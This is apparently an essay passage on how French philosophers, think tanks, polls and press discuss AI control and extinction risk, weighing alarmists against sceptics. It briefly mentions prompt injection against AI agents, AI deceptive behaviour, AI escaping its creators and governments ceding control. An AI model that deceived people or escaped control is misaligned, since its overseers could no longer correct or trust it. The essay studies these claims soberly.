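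The French thinkers Andler and Giraud both discuss control of AI, but a recent survey of the French debate omits them. Labourdette (2026), in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, sorts the debate into five families, from the pharmacological critique to theories of the extended mind. AI safety is not among them, and he treats predictions of humanity's end as part of a sterile catastrophism.

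Andler did so even while accusing technology companies of exaggerating. He told Forestier that superintelligence, unlike the atomic bomb, is not a proven danger, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes himself look like the most important person in history with his warnings. In the same interview he said that it may be impossible to control a very complex AI system in advance, because its "values" emerge from its complexity and nobody can fix them beforehand. He also imagined governments giving up control voluntarily, by coming to trust such systems blindly and handing over whole areas of national life, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. Alombert told Verdier and Lemoine that general-purpose AI is unsustainable and that AI agents are vulnerable to attackers who slip hostile instructions into what the agents read.

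France also has organisations that work on safety directly. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* describes the centre as an independent think tank devoted to preventing major risks from AI. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, spoke about the race to superintelligence at a Paris seminar on AI and philosophy, in a session titled ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?*

In a poll that CeSIA commissioned from OpinionWay, 75% of French respondents feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. Only 8% wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. CeSIA presents this as a rejection of President Macron's promise in February 2025 that France would accelerate. It is, but half of the respondents chose neither course, so there was no majority for slowing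 down either. Because CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, its poll should be compared with another survey. In one by Public First for Politico, 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* that only Germany and Spain had markedly lower figures among the six Western countries surveyed.

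The press began to cover the subject seriously in 2026. In May, Le Grand Continent, which had published Xun's twenty pages, ran *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (Storchan, 2026), which introduces the researcher Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people are creating something able to replace or even destroy them. In September, the journal published *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* (Puel, 2026), a long piece on the view of OpenAI's chief scientist that AI is about to escape its creators. Two days later, Atlantico asked several commentators about an estimated 10% risk of extinction in *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026).

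The other side replied just as directly. Yann LeCun, the French pioneer of deep learning, does not fear human extinction and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is deluding himself, according to a Developpez.com article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. Jean-Lou Fourquet and Jean Cattan see the real danger in what AI does to democracy, as the subtitle of their October article, "our souls served on a platter", suggests (Fourquet and Cattan (2026), *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*).

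Others argue that fear of AI benefits the companies developing it. Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, argued that AI start-ups attract investors by warning of the end of the world, because a technology able to destroy humanity must also be powerful enough to save it. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), in the trade-union magazine NVO, adds that such talk lets technology companies steer public debate and influence regulation, and claims that research has repeatedly refuted it.

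Companies gain from looking powerful, but a warning can be both self-serving and true. According to Stubbs (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, some Silicon Valley figures have resigned out of fear. Self-interest is a poor explanation for their fear, since people who leave a company give up much of what they would gain by promoting it. Research has not refuted the danger either. The deceptive behaviour that Giraud discusses is far from proof that AI will cause human extinction, but it is some evidence that AI is difficult to control.

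The French debate does address AI safety, but Alombert and Andler distrust the way AI companies frame the subject. Extinction gets more attention in the French press than in their philosophy. Neither speaks for Philosophie Magazine, which may have joined the 2026 argument over extinction on either side.
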